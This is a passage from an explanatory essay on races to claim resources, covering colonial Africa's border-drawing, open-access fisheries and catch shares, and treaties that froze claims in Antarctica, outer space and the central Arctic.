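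The conference's rules helped keep the peace between European powers, but agreements between pairs of governments did more. In 1890 Britain gave Portugal an ultimatum over the land around Lake Malawi, and in 1898 Britain and France came close to war twice, at Fashoda and at Bussa on the Niger. None of these disputes became a war between European powers. The agreements, such as those Britain made with France in 1889, Germany in 1890 and Portugal in 1891, divided land among the claimants and set none aside.

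### Why claimants had to learn about the land

At first, the powers knew very little about the interior. Lord Salisbury joked that "we have been giving away mountains and rivers and lakes to each other" without knowing exactly where they were. Wanting more territory then gave the powers a reason to learn the geography.

Under the principle of suzerainty, a power that had a recognised treaty with a ruler could claim all the land under that ruler's authority, so one signature from the head of a large state might secure more land than fifty from village chiefs. A rival could challenge a treaty by showing that the person who signed it was subordinate to someone else. The other side also had a reason to check how far a ruler's land extended because, as Paine and colleagues note in *African Borders*, a shorter account of their study, both European agents and African leaders had reasons to exaggerate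 it.

The border between Nigeria and Niger shows how this worked. In 1890 France agreed that Britain should have everything that "fairly belongs" to Sokoto. Neither side knew where Sokoto ended, so they drew a straight line from the Niger River to Lake Chad. France later learned that some states north of Sokoto were independent of it. One was Maradi, where the former rulers of Katsina had settled after Sokoto's forces drove them out. They had stayed independent by constant fighting. France also wanted a route through inhabited country to link its colonies, because the land it had received was mostly desert. The two governments changed the line in 1898, when they still knew little about the area, and again in 1904. The final version left Maradi to France and passed 15 kilometres south of the town.

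To see how common this was, Paine and colleagues read treaties, colonial documents and more than a hundred histories, and wrote a case study of each of the 107 borders. They counted a historical political frontier as having directly affected a border if they found evidence that Europeans deliberately placed the border in an area known to match that frontier. They found such evidence for 66 borders, or 62%.

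Of the 66 borders, 47 followed the frontiers of precolonial African states. Those 47 make up 44% of all borders. The other 19 followed the frontiers of white settlements, Ottoman territory, Liberia or, in a few cases, the grazing areas of nomads. The researchers had to judge what counted as a direct effect, and a border could qualify even if only part of it followed the old frontier.

A statistical test that does not depend on these judgements supports the same conclusion. Paine and colleagues divided the continent into 10,341 squares, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator, and mapped 46 precolonial states onto them. After controlling for geography, population and other factors, they estimated a 23.8% chance that a square on the edge of such a state contained a modern border, compared with 14.2% for other squares. For squares entirely inside a state, the chance was 6.6%, compared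 with 16.0% elsewhere. Africa's largest lakes had an even stronger effect, raising the chance from 14.4% to 50%.

Straight borders are also less common in Africa than people often suppose. Paine and colleagues find that straight lines of any kind are the main feature of only 37% of African borders, although economists have repeated an estimate that 80% follow lines of latitude and longitude. Most borders in deserts are straight, but fewer than a quarter are elsewhere in Africa.

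### What the treaties meant for African rulers

*Treaties, Borders, and the Partition of Africa* argues that at least some treaties between African rulers and Europeans were genuine contracts that both sides regarded as binding, and that certain rulers sought European allies to advance their own political interests. A ruler at war with a neighbour, for example, might want a European protector.

But signing a treaty was much riskier for the ruler than for the European power. The treaties typically gave the European government control of a state's foreign relations and left its internal affairs to the ruler. European governments later ignored that limit and imposed their own administration. The legal historian Charles Alexandrowicz interpreted the General Act as an agreement among the powers to let each other do this. African rulers had no seat at the conference and could not appeal to the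 other signatories, which were mostly doing the same thing.

Rulers could sometimes still change a border. In 1922 Britain and Belgium divided former German East Africa in a way that cut off Gisaka, a historically Rwandan district, from Rwanda. Rwanda's ruler, Musinga, protested with the support of the Belgians and the Catholic Church, and Rwanda regained the district in 1924. Ethiopia had much more success by using force. The European powers ignored the borders that Emperor Menelik II claimed in 1891, but after his army defeated Italy in 1896, Italy, Britain and France acknowledged Ethiopia's independence and gave him much of the land he wanted.

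Peoples without a central government had fewer ways to resist division. When Britain and France reconsidered the borders of Germany's former colony of Togo after the First World War, they reunited the kingdom of Dagomba, whose ruler had petitioned for it. They considered reuniting the Ewe too, but left them divided because the Ewe had no clear political frontier to follow. Knowledge of local conditions therefore helped people mainly when it supported some power's claim.

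### The Congo Free State

Leopold gained more from Berlin than anyone else. Governments recognised his association's claim to the Congo, and in 1885 the territory became the Congo Free State, which the German Federal Foreign Office describes as his private property. In return, all the signatories promised free trade there. They also bound themselves to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes" and to help suppress slavery.

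Leopold's officials got round the free-trade rules by declaring all "vacant" land state property, including forests where people hunted and gathered. Foreign merchants were still free to trade, but the rubber and ivory now belonged to the state or to companies it favoured. The state made villagers collect rubber for little or no pay and enforced its quotas by taking hostages, burning villages, and killing and mutilating people. Historians' estimates of the loss of life run into the millions, though nobody took a reliable census before or during Leopold's rule. After an international campaign, Belgium took over the colony in 1908.

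The General Act protected the claimants from each other far better than it protected the people living in the territories they claimed. It gave the Congolese no way to enforce its promises about their welfare. The governments that could have enforced them had little to gain from a quarrel with Leopold, and took more than twenty years to force a change.

Leopold's claim to the mineral-rich southern province of Katanga lasted for a similar reason. *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa* (Michalopoulos and Papaioannou, 2011) recounts how he took it as compensation for another area that France insisted on getting. Neither side knew that Katanga would turn out to be the richest part of the Congo. When British imperialists such as Cecil Rhodes later learned its value and wanted it, their government refused to help because it had recognised Leopold's map in 1885.

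### Lasting effects on divided peoples

Michalopoulos and Papaioannou used the partition as a natural experiment. If Europeans divided some peoples and not others more or less by accident, later differences between divided and undivided peoples are probably due to the borders. The researchers laid modern borders over a map of 825 ethnic homelands that the anthropologist George Murdock published in 1959, and counted a group as split if at least 10% of its land lay in a second country. By this measure, the borders split 229 groups, or 28%.

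They then compared the homelands using records of political violence from 1997 to 2013. The working paper estimated that conflict was about 40% more intense in split homelands. The American Economic Association's *Are colonial-era borders drawn by Europeans holding Africa back?* (2016) reports a larger estimate from the published version, about 57% more violent incidents, and compares this with the effect of having oil in the region. Survey data on more than 85,000 households in 20 countries also showed that members of split groups had fewer possessions and less education than other people in the same country.

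One likely explanation is that people can get help from relatives and allies across the border. Diola rebels in southern Senegal, for example, received support from Guinea-Bissau and the Gambia, where many Diola also live. Governments may then discriminate against a split group because they suspect it of helping a neighbour.

The border study casts some doubt on the assumption that the divisions were accidental. If Europeans usually kept states whole, they must have divided mainly peoples without states, who might have suffered more violence for reasons other than being divided. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou checked for this kind of difference and found that split and unsplit homelands were similar in geography, earlier wars and several other respects, though split ones were larger and more often contained lakes.

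Paine and colleagues reply that Murdock's map is too inaccurate to settle the matter. It lists 32 split groups as having had states, but they agree in only two cases that the group had a state and a border divided its core. They do not dispute the findings on violence. Foreign armies also intervened more often in split homelands than in nearby border areas with undivided groups, which the lack of an earlier state cannot easily explain. The harm from splitting groups is therefore probably real, but the 57% figure is less certain than it looks.

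Better-drawn borders might not have helped much. Paine and colleagues argue that any fixed lines would have divided peoples who lived in scattered, overlapping communities. Kingdoms that were kept whole still lost their independence, and colonial governments usually put several unrelated peoples into one large territory. Neither study can measure how much partition as a whole harmed Africans, because both compare places that Europeans colonised in somewhat different ways.

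### Why the borders outlasted the empires

Individual claims changed hands quite often. Governments made 21 large transfers of African territory in the twentieth century, and the median transfer was larger than Sierra Leone. Germany lost all its African colonies about thirty years after claiming them, and most of the other empires in Africa had ended by the late 1960s.

The borders lasted longer. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou explain that African leaders at independence feared that redrawing the borders would threaten their own positions, while the departing Europeans wanted to protect business deals with their former colonies. Every new state except Somalia and Morocco accepted the borders it had inherited. Young gives more credit to cooperation among African governments, which founded the Organization of African Unity in 1963. Its members agreed not to interfere in each other's affairs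 and helped each other preserve their territory.

This was a kind of freeze on claims, and it has held for sixty years among states with small armies and many possible grievances. Most governments had good reason to leave their borders alone, because reopening one would have invited challenges to the others. Even so, nearly two million Africans had died defending the inherited borders by 1993, according to an estimate by the Kenyan scholar Ali Mazrui that Young cites.

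Even the states that broke away mostly used colonial lines. Eritrea had been an Italian colony before it became part of Ethiopia. When Sudan and South Sudan prepared to separate, the historian Douglas Johnson explained that, in theory, archivists should be able to find the border by looking up where British officials had put the provincial boundary markers before 1956.

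## Catch records: high-seas fishing and the race to fish

A colonial power could claim land in 1890 and leave it unused until 1920, but a fishing crew on the high seas owns only the fish it has caught. A crew that wants to be sure of a share therefore has to catch it now. This race may destroy the fish stock, whereas land that people settle too early usually survives.

Catch records show the harm a race to fish can do. Since about 2012, satellites have tracked individual boats closely enough for researchers to see what crews do when they learn a ban is coming.

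### Why open access leaves no profit

In the summer of 1951, the Canadian economist Scott Gordon studied the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island. According to Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2023), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, he found that catches had not risen in years although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially, a pattern particularly clear in the lobster fishery. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that what people call depletion or overexploitation is really a sign that the sea yields no rent.

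His model has three main equations. The fish stock is P = a − bL, where a is its size without fishing, L is the yearly catch and b is how much each tonne of yearly catch lowers the stock. The catch is L = cEP, where E is the number of boats and c is the share of the stock that each boat catches. The total cost is qE, where q is the cost of running one boat.

Suppose a stock would be 40,000 tonnes if nobody fished, and each tonne of yearly catch lowers it by 5 tonnes. A boat catches 1% of the stock a year, costs $100,000 a year to run, including normal wages, and sells its fish for $1,000 a tonne. The fishery then settles down as follows:

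| Boats | Stock (tonnes) | Total catch (tonnes) | Catch per boat (tonnes) | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 200 | $2.0 million |
| 40 | 13,333 | 5,333 | 133 | $1.3 million |
| 60 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 100 | 0 |

A sole owner would run 20 boats because that number earns the highest rent. Under open access, someone will add a 21st, because it would catch 195 tonnes and make a profit of $95,000. But half of those fish would otherwise have gone to the other 20 boats, so the total catch rises by only 98 tonnes, which is worth less than the new boat costs. Boats keep arriving until there are 60 and each one just covers its costs. The fleet then catches 50% more than 20 boats did but earns no rent.

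Boats stop arriving when the stock is so thin that a year's fishing only just pays for itself. In the example this happens at 10,000 tonnes. If better sonar let each boat catch 2% of the stock for the same money, it would happen at 5,000 tonnes. How fast the fish breed affects how many boats it takes to reach that level, but not the level itself. Better technology can therefore shrink the stock without making the crews any richer.

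These equations simplify the biology so much that total catch always rises as boats join, however few fish are left. Parent and colleagues credit the biologist Milner Schaefer with adding a proper account of population growth three years after Gordon's article. In Schaefer's version, a stock grows fastest at a medium size, so too many boats eventually reduce the total catch as well as the profit.

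Gordon thought the only solution was to put each fishery under a single authority, as private or government property. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, points out that he proposed this at almost the same time as governments first claimed ocean fisheries. Bishop objects that economists have misunderstood common property. Communities have shared pastures and fishing grounds under their own rules for centuries, which is quite different from letting anyone use them. This is fair criticism of Gordon's wording, but his arithmetic still applies where no group can keep outsiders away, as on most of the high seas in his time.

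### How governments divided the coastal sea

On 28 September 1945, President Harry Truman proclaimed American control over the natural resources of the continental shelf, the shallow seabed that slopes away from the coast. In a second proclamation the same day, he asserted a right to set up fishery conservation zones in the high seas off the American coast. He claimed the seabed before most of it was in use. Oil companies drilled the first well out of sight of land two years later, in about six metres of water, though the shelf extends to depths of nearly 200 metres.

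Truman left the water above the shelf as high seas, but in 1947 Chile and Peru each claimed the sea out to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres). Iceland extended its fishing limit in stages, from 4 miles in 1952 to 200 in 1975, while Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers in what newspapers called the Cod Wars. Britain gave way and soon declared its own 200-mile fishing zone, after the United States had passed a similar law in 1976. By the time the Law of the Sea Convention recognised these areas as "exclusive economic zones" in 1982, many coastal states had claimed one.

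This was a scramble in which governments copied each other. Once a neighbour had closed its waters, a state that kept its own open gave away fish and got none in return. But the scramble consumed far fewer resources than the one for Africa, mainly because a state's coastline determined what it could claim. Peru could not take the sea off Iceland by getting there first, so it had no reason to hurry ships there. A state also did not have to fish in its zone to keep it.

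The coastline rule still allowed some waste. Under the convention, a rock that cannot support human habitation or economic life gets no exclusive economic zone. Japan has encased the tiny outcrops of Okinotorishima in concrete to protect them from erosion, and claims a large zone around them that China and South Korea dispute. The rule also disadvantaged landlocked states, which got no zone.

The new zones ended open access along most coasts, at least in law, and governments could now exclude foreign boats. But the owners of those boats still had loans and crews to pay, and some fleets went looking for fish just beyond the zones.

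### The Donut Hole

The Donut Hole is a patch of high seas in the middle of the Bering Sea, with the American and Russian zones all around it. In the 1980s, as American boats took over the fishing in the American zone, ships from Japan, South Korea, Poland, China and the Soviet Union fished the Donut Hole for pollock, a white fish that often ends up in fish fingers. The figures that governments later reported, which NOAA Fisheries, the American fisheries agency, has published, give the catch for each year. The right-hand column shows the catch in the eastern Bering Sea, inside the American zone:

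| Year | Donut Hole (tonnes) | Eastern Bering Sea (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 181,200 | 1,092,055 |
| 1985 | 363,400 | 1,139,676 |
| 1986 | 1,039,800 | 1,141,993 |
| 1987 | 1,326,300 | 859,416 |
| 1988 | 1,395,900 | 1,228,721 |
| 1989 | 1,447,600 | 1,229,600 |
| 1990 | 917,400 | 1,455,193 |
| 1991 | 293,400 | 1,217,301 |
| 1992 | 10,000 | 1,164,440 |
| 1993 | 1,957 | 1,198,790 |

The catch rose eightfold in five years and then fell by more than 99% in three. Altogether the ships took about 7 million tonnes. In 1989 alone they caught roughly 42% of the estimated stock. Kevin Bailey, in *An Empty Donut Hole* (2011), calls it "the most spectacular fishery collapse in North American history", bigger than the collapses of northern cod and Pacific sardine. According to the journalist's site craigmedred.news (2024), the fleets probably also caught a significant number of Chinook salmon by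 accident, though nobody knows how many.

The pollock have not recovered since an international moratorium on fishing them began in 1993. The estimated stock fell from about 4 million tonnes in 1988 to 820,000 in 1994 and 183,000 in 2009. These estimates are rough because they assume that the fish around Bogoslof Island, in the American zone, make up 60% of the total. Test fishing also found few pollock. Two Polish ships caught 43 in 22 hauls in 1995, and three South Korean ships caught one in about a week of searching in 2006.

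Overfishing probably explains only part of the decline, since the stock kept shrinking for years after the ships left. According to NOAA Fisheries (2015), scientists don't know to what extent the pollock that spawn near Bogoslof Island replenish their own numbers. If many of the basin's fish came from elsewhere in good years, the fleets may have removed a surplus that would have been slow to return in any case.

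The eastern Bering Sea fishery suggests that pollock can survive heavy fishing if someone limits the total catch. The catch there has fluctuated, falling to about 811,000 tonnes in 2009, but it has never collapsed. According to KUCB's *Federal fisheries managers hold Bering Sea pollock catch steady* (2025), the regional fishery council recommended a limit of 1.375 million tonnes for 2026, unchanged from 2025. This is a different stock in different waters, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the catch limit.

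Exclusive control did not protect the fish near Bogoslof Island very well either. By convention, governments treat them as part of the same stock as the Donut Hole pollock. In 1991, when the collapse was well under way, boats caught 264,760 tonnes near Bogoslof, nearly as much as in the Donut Hole. The American government could have stopped this fishing at any time, but it would have borne the whole loss, while foreign fleets could have caught some of the fish it spared.

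Governments gave up almost nothing when they agreed on the moratorium, because the fishing had already practically ended by itself. Only a handful of countries fished there, and they had kept going even though their own catch figures had been falling steeply since 1990. In the central Arctic Ocean, by contrast, governments agreed to ban commercial fishing before any had started.

### Paying fleets to stay at sea

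In Gordon's model, boats stop arriving when they no longer make money. Many governments put off that point by paying for fuel, new vessels or access to foreign waters. In the example above, suppose a government pays half the cost of every boat. Owners now need only $50,000 worth of fish per boat to break even, so the fleet grows from 60 boats to 140 and the stock falls from 10,000 tonnes to 5,000. The catch is worth $7 million and costs $14 million to land. Taxpayers cover the other $7 million, and the owners still make no profit.

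Sala and colleagues estimated in *The economics of fishing the high seas* (2018) that governments spent $4.2 billion supporting high-seas fishing in 2014. Without subsidies, up to 54% of the high-seas grounds then in use would have been unprofitable. A World Trade Organization agreement that took effect in September 2025 bans some of these payments, including subsidies for fishing in parts of the high seas that no international body manages.

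A government may pay for fishing that loses money to protect jobs in its ports, but it may also want to protect its share of future quotas. International fishing bodies often take past catches into account when they divide up quotas, so a country that brings its fleet home for ten years risks getting a smaller share later. Unprofitable fishing can then be a way of keeping a claim, much as homesteaders kept theirs by living on land that could hardly support them.

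### Fishing before a ban

The Phoenix Islands Protected Area is a stretch of the central Pacific about the size of California. It belongs to Kiribati, an island country whose waters are rich in tuna. Kiribati closed the area to all commercial fishing on 1 January 2015. The earliest mention of a full closure found in a Google search dates from 1 September 2013, so crews had up to sixteen months to anticipate it.

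*The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) used this period to test whether people take more of a resource when they expect to lose access to it. The data came from Global Fishing Watch, which uses satellite signals to work out where vessels are and whether they are fishing. For every day from 2012 to 2016, the researchers added up the hours of fishing per 1,000 square kilometres inside the future reserve and in the waters around Kiribati's other two island groups. Those waters are 500 to 1,000 kilometres away, and boats there caught mostly the same kinds of tuna under similar national rules.

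Until August 2013, fishing in the two areas followed nearly identical trends. Then it rose in the future reserve and stayed about the same in the comparison area. Over the whole period before the ban, crews fished 130% more in the reserve than expected from the comparison area. Once the ban began, fishing there fell almost to zero. McDermott and colleagues calculate that the ban took a year and a half to make up for the extra fishing.

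RNZ's *End of Phoenix Protected Area poses threat to migratory fish* (2021) reports that Kiribati announced in November 2021 that it would reopen the area to commercial fishing. By then the ban had lasted just under seven years, so a surge of this size would have offset more than a fifth of the fishing the ban prevented.

The surge is hard to explain if the area was under pure open access, because crews should already have fished it until no profit was left, and a coming ban would have given them no reason to fish more. McDermott and colleagues suggest that the fishery may still have been adjusting, or that some fleets had partial rights. Kiribati sold fishing days to certain vessels, and experienced crews knew the waters better than newcomers. Fleets did increase their fishing roughly in proportion to how much they already did there, and South Korean vessels dominated both before and during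 the surge, so the extra fishing came mainly from boats with an established position to lose.

Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018), in *Unraveling the blue paradox*, reject the whole explanation. They attribute the surge to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that moves tuna around, and note that fishing also rose in other countries' zones and on the high seas. The comparison area, Kiribati's other two island groups, makes this objection more plausible. One group lies west of the reserve and the other east, so if tuna moved from west to east, a fall in fishing around one might cancel a rise around the other, leaving the total flat.

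However, McDermott and colleagues found the same pattern after controlling for sea temperature, and the gap opened in late 2013, more than a year before the strong El Niño of 2015. Some of the surge was probably a response to the coming ban. But the 130% estimate comes from one reserve and relies on a disputed comparison, so it isn't a reliable general rate.

A closure in the Atlantic produced no surge in fishing beforehand. On 15 September 2016 President Barack Obama created a marine reserve off New England, and most commercial fishing there had to stop two months later. Lynham (2022), in *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*, checked vessel tracks for a rush. Several tuna boats appeared inside the reserve during those two months, but fishing increased just as much in the waters nearby, so the likely reason was a good autumn for tuna.

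Crews had little to gain from rushing to fish there. Less than 1% of the fishing by the fleets in Lynham's study had taken place inside the reserve's boundaries, and the squid and mackerel seasons hadn't properly started. Fishing inside the reserve also didn't increase when President Donald Trump reopened it in 2020. The two cases are compatible if notice of a ban causes a rush only where people already value what they are about to lose.

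McDermott and colleagues also estimated what would happen if governments announced enough reserves to cover 30% of the world's ocean. If every announcement had the same effect as the one in Kiribati, the share of overfished fisheries would rise temporarily from 65% to 72%. This is only a thought experiment, and the New England case suggests that many announcements would have less effect.

They advise spending less time designing reserves. This has a drawback, because the slow part is usually negotiating with the people who will have to obey the rules. Governments that refuse to honour claims made during a pause on claims can backdate the refusal to the day somebody first proposed the pause. A fishing ban cannot be backdated this way, because nobody can put back a tuna that has been landed. Backdating would also come too late for any resource that people use up, such as metal from an asteroid,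 once they had taken it.

### Sharing out the catch

A limit on the total catch can save a stock without ending the race to fish. By the early 1990s, so many boats were waiting to fish for halibut in the main areas off Alaska that the season there had shrunk to two or three openings a year of about 24 hours each. Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017) notes that in some areas crews caught the whole limit in under a week. Crews knew when each pause in fishing would end, and they spent it preparing to fish as fast as possible afterward.

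Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith describe the harms of such races in *Slowing the race to fish*. Owners buy bigger boats and engines than they need. Because everyone lands fish at the same time, much of the catch is frozen or canned instead of sold fresh at a higher price. Crews also take more risks in an already dangerous job.

In 1995 Alaska's halibut fishery switched to catch shares, which give each holder a fixed percentage of the year's catch limit. Someone with 1% of a 10,000-tonne limit may catch 100 tonnes, in March or in October, and loses nothing if a neighbour goes out first. The season has since lasted about eight months. The total catch was already limited before the switch, so the longer season came from dividing that limit into shares.

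To see whether this was typical, Birkenbach and colleagues compared 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar fisheries that did not, before and after each change. On average, seasons became clearly longer under catch shares. *North America's Net Gains*, published by EDF, an environmental group that campaigns for catch shares, reports that the average season in the fisheries it covers shrank from 84 days to 63 in the years before the change and was 245 days five years after it.

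Not every season got longer: in New England, the cod season lengthened while the season for haddock, which the same boats catch, shortened. Birkenbach's dissertation, *More Value From the Same Fish* (2018), explains that when crews spread out their catch of a valuable species, they may catch a cheaper one earlier to fit around it. A shorter season in such a case reflects planning much more than racing. Birkenbach, Lee and Smith (2024), in *Counterfactual Modeling*, simulated New England's groundfish fleet as a whole with and without catch shares, and found that catch shares led to longer, more even seasons, fewer closures and somewhat higher revenue.

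Slower fishing does not necessarily mean more fish. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, 2008) examines catch records from 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. It counts a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch is below 10% of its past maximum. By this measure, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003. The proportion was about half as high among the 121 fisheries with catch shares as among the others.

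Governments might have chosen healthier fisheries for catch shares, and many of the 121 were in a few places such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. Costello therefore matched them with similar fisheries elsewhere. This reduced the difference in the collapse rate from 13.7 percentage points in a simple comparison to about 7. The difference grew by roughly half a point with each year of catch shares, about as fast as collapse was spreading among the other fisheries. In a simulation where every fishery switched to catch shares in 1970, only 9% had collapsed by 2003.

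It is harder to say which part of the reform produced the benefit. Catch shares divide up a total that scientists have helped to set, while many of the world's other fisheries may have had no effective limit. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the limit, and American evidence suggests this. *Fair Shares?* (Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues, 2026), a critical report on the country's 17 catch share programmes, cites research in which crews threw away 31% less unwanted fish within five years of switching to catch shares, but fish populations hardly changed in size.

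### Who received the shares

Officials usually gave out the first shares according to how much each person or company had caught, so those who had raced hardest before the reform got the most from it. Spiegel and colleagues note that Alaska's programme took 14 years of deliberation. During that time, anyone who suspected that shares would depend on past catches had a reason to build up a record by fishing more than was profitable. This is probably as close as a fishery can come to anticipatory claiming, since the extra fish matter less than the future right they help to secure.

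Later arrivals have to buy shares. In 2017 a halibut share in the main Alaskan areas cost about $60 per pound of fish it let the holder catch. Linda Behnken, head of an association of longline fishermen there, told Mongabay that the shares are great for people who hold them but have made entry very difficult for coastal residents without much capital. Alaska limits how much one person may own, and with a few exceptions only individuals, not corporations, may buy shares. In New England, the number of groundfish boats fell from 601 to 450 after the reform, and a fifth of the businesses took about 85% of the earnings.

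Some of this is intended. If 60 boats are doing the work of 20, ending the waste means removing 40. Owners who sell their shares get paid for leaving, but their crews usually don't. American law treats a catch share as a privilege that the government can withdraw, but Spiegel and colleagues find that holders often treat it as property. The longer people have paid high prices for shares, the harder it will be for any government to take them back or redistribute them.

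MacAskill's idea of dividing up the universe before people decide what to do with it resembles a catch share, except that everyone would get an equal part. Experience with fisheries supports his claim that secure shares can stop a race. But the people who agreed to catch shares were mostly existing users who expected to receive something, and an equal division among everyone alive would have offered them far less.

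Catch shares also need someone who can keep outsiders away. The coastal state can do this inside its 200-mile zone. On the high seas, governments have to agree on quotas, and a ship's owner can often register it in a country that has not joined the agreement. Lawson and Smith (2023), in *A synthetic control approach*, studied seven high-seas stocks that one international tuna body manages with quotas, and could credibly estimate the quotas' effect on five. Quotas seem to have reduced the rate at which boats killed fish in three of these stocks and increased it in the other two.

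## Comparison cases: treaties that froze claims, and claims being filed now

Historians study Oklahoma and the Scramble for Africa because people rushed there, so these cases cannot show how often people avoid a rush. In other cases, governments have agreed to stop claiming territory in Antarctica, to ban territorial claims in space, and to keep fishing fleets out of the central Arctic Ocean before anyone had fished there.

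### Antarctica

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula, the part nearest South America. No country claims a large sector in the west. According to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*, some other countries recognise none of the claims. The United States and Russia maintain a "basis of claim", meaning they could still make their own claims.

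Much as in Africa, claims to Antarctica multiplied, though none of the claimants had anything to mine or farm there. Norway announced its claim in January 1939, days before a German expedition reached the same coast. In the 1940s and 1950s, Britain, Argentina and Chile tried to show something like effective occupation by building huts, opening post offices and removing each other's flags. In 1952 an Argentine party fired a machine gun over the heads of British men landing at Hope Bay.

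Twelve countries worked in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme. They set up more than 55 research stations for it, according to Wikipedia's *Antarctic Treaty System*. The same twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959, and it took effect in 1961.

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty leaves open who owns what. No activity while the treaty is in force can support, weaken or create a claim (United Nations, 1961). Countries may not make new claims or enlarge old ones. Signing the treaty doesn't count as giving up a claim or recognising anyone else's.

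The Antarctic Treaty removed most of the reward for racing. Before 1959, an Argentine hut strengthened Argentina's case against Britain, so Britain had a reason to build one too. Since then, a new hut has had no legal effect. The treaty also suspended the holding condition, so a claimant keeps its claim even if it leaves its sector empty.

Some governments have still prepared in case the treaty ends. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where she gave birth in January 1978. Countries that joined later must also meet a holding condition before they can vote at treaty meetings, but it at least produces science, because they have to do substantial research, for example by running a station.

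The original Antarctic Treaty had no rules on mining. After oil prices jumped in 1973 and a research ship found traces of gas under the Ross Sea, the members began to worry about a race for minerals. In 1977 they asked companies to hold off while they negotiated. In June 1988 they adopted a convention that would have allowed mining by permit.

The convention could not take effect without the claimants, and in 1989 Australia and France refused to ratify it, citing environmental reasons. The Exxon Valdez had just spilled oil off Alaska, and an Argentine supply ship had leaked fuel near the Antarctic Peninsula. Some Australian ministers also disliked giving up possible royalties from land that Australia claims. In October 1991 the members signed a protocol that bans all mineral activity except scientific research.

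The ban has no end date, although many people believe it expires in 2048. Until then, members can change it only by unanimous agreement. From 2048 any voting member can call a review conference, but lifting the ban would still require binding rules on mining and ratification by all 26 countries that had a vote in 1991. A country can leave the protocol only if the conference adopts a change that hasn't taken effect within three years. Its withdrawal takes effect two years after it announces that it is leaving.

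A unanimity rule makes a freeze hard to agree on but also hard to undo. Australia and France used it to block the permit system in 1989, and either country could block its return now.

### Outer space and the central Arctic

When governments negotiated the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, none had a territorial claim in space to preserve. Article II makes outer space, including the Moon and planets, "not subject to national appropriation", and rules out use and occupation as ways of acquiring it. Martinez and Johnson, in *Is space a Global Common?*, read this as making appropriation legally impossible without forbidding physical activity, so a country can build a base on the Moon, but this cannot make the ground under it national territory.

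Article I of the Outer Space Treaty gives every country the freedom to explore and use space. The treaty froze claims to territory but left use open, and it did not settle who owns metal a company mines from an asteroid.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to fill this gap. It made the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and committed its members to setting up an international regime once mining was "about to become feasible". The L5 Society, an American group that favoured settling space, campaigned against it, and *Star Wars* (2025), a report by the left-wing think tank Common Wealth, credits the group with stopping the United States from joining. Martinez and Johnson count 17 members after Saudi Arabia withdrew, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. The agreement also set a bad time for the negotiations, because when mining is about to become feasible,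 the countries closest to it know that they have the most to lose by sharing.

Governments acted at an earlier stage in the central Arctic Ocean. The 200-mile zones of Canada, Greenland, Norway, Russia and the United States surround about 2.8 million square kilometres of high seas there, like a much larger Donut Hole. Ice used to cover this area all year, but some of the ice now melts in summer. In October 2018 the five coastal states (Denmark signed for Greenland) and China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the European Union agreed not to fish there commercially until scientists know what stocks exist and governments have rules for managing them. They also set up a joint research programme.

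The Arctic agreement took effect in June 2021 and runs for 16 years. It then renews every five years unless a member objects, so any one of the ten can end it from 2037. The Antarctic mining ban has the opposite default, since one country can keep it in place. The Arctic agreement is also the closest existing model for a long reflection, though on a very small scale, because its members are holding off until they know more.

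### Whether freezes succeed only when little is at stake

One reason to discount these successes is that governments may have given up only what they didn't want. The freezes compare as follows:

| | Expected value at signing | Countries able to claim or use it | How others can check | What existing claimants kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic territory, 1959 | Little commercial value, some military value | About 12 | Inspection of any station at any time | All their claims |
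| Territory in space, 1967 | Great prestige, no early profit | 2 | A claim must be public to be any use | Nobody had claims |
| Antarctic minerals, 1991 | Unknown, and decades away | Perhaps 10 to 20 | Inspection, and mines are hard to hide | All their claims |
| Central Arctic fish, 2018 | Unknown, probably low | 10, counting the EU as one | Satellite tracking of ships | Their 200-mile zones and seabed rights |

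The first column supports the suspicion, because none of the signatories gave up anything it could have sold within a few years. The preamble to the Arctic agreement describes commercial fishing there as unlikely to become viable in the near future.

Antarctica also shows how the same governments treat an unused resource and one that is already valuable. They banned mining when nobody was doing it, but they have found it much harder to agree on reserves in the Southern Ocean, where they manage fishing and some of them already catch krill and toothfish. After they created a large reserve in the Ross Sea in 2016, China and Russia blocked proposals for others for years.

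The deep seabed is also a failure, though a partial one. In the 1960s and 1970s, companies expected to mine it soon for manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national limits the common heritage of mankind. But President Reagan refused to sign the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982 because of its mining rules, and the United States has never joined. Most other industrial countries stayed out until a new agreement relaxed the rules in 1994.

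Antarctica had little commercial value, but it still mattered militarily. In 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union each had reason to fear that the other would put military bases there, and three claimants had been sending warships. Freezing the claims would save these countries the cost of competing. Antarctica was probably closer to the stag hunt described earlier, since each side mainly wanted to be sure that the others would stay out too.

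It also matters whether a freeze signed early will hold once the resource becomes valuable. In 1976, when communications satellites had made the orbit above the equator valuable, eight equatorial countries claimed sovereignty over the parts of it above their land. Other governments pointed to Article II, and the claim failed. But this was an easy test of the freeze, because the equatorial countries could not launch a satellite or remove anyone else's. No signatory to any freeze in the table has yet been able to make a large profit by breaking it.

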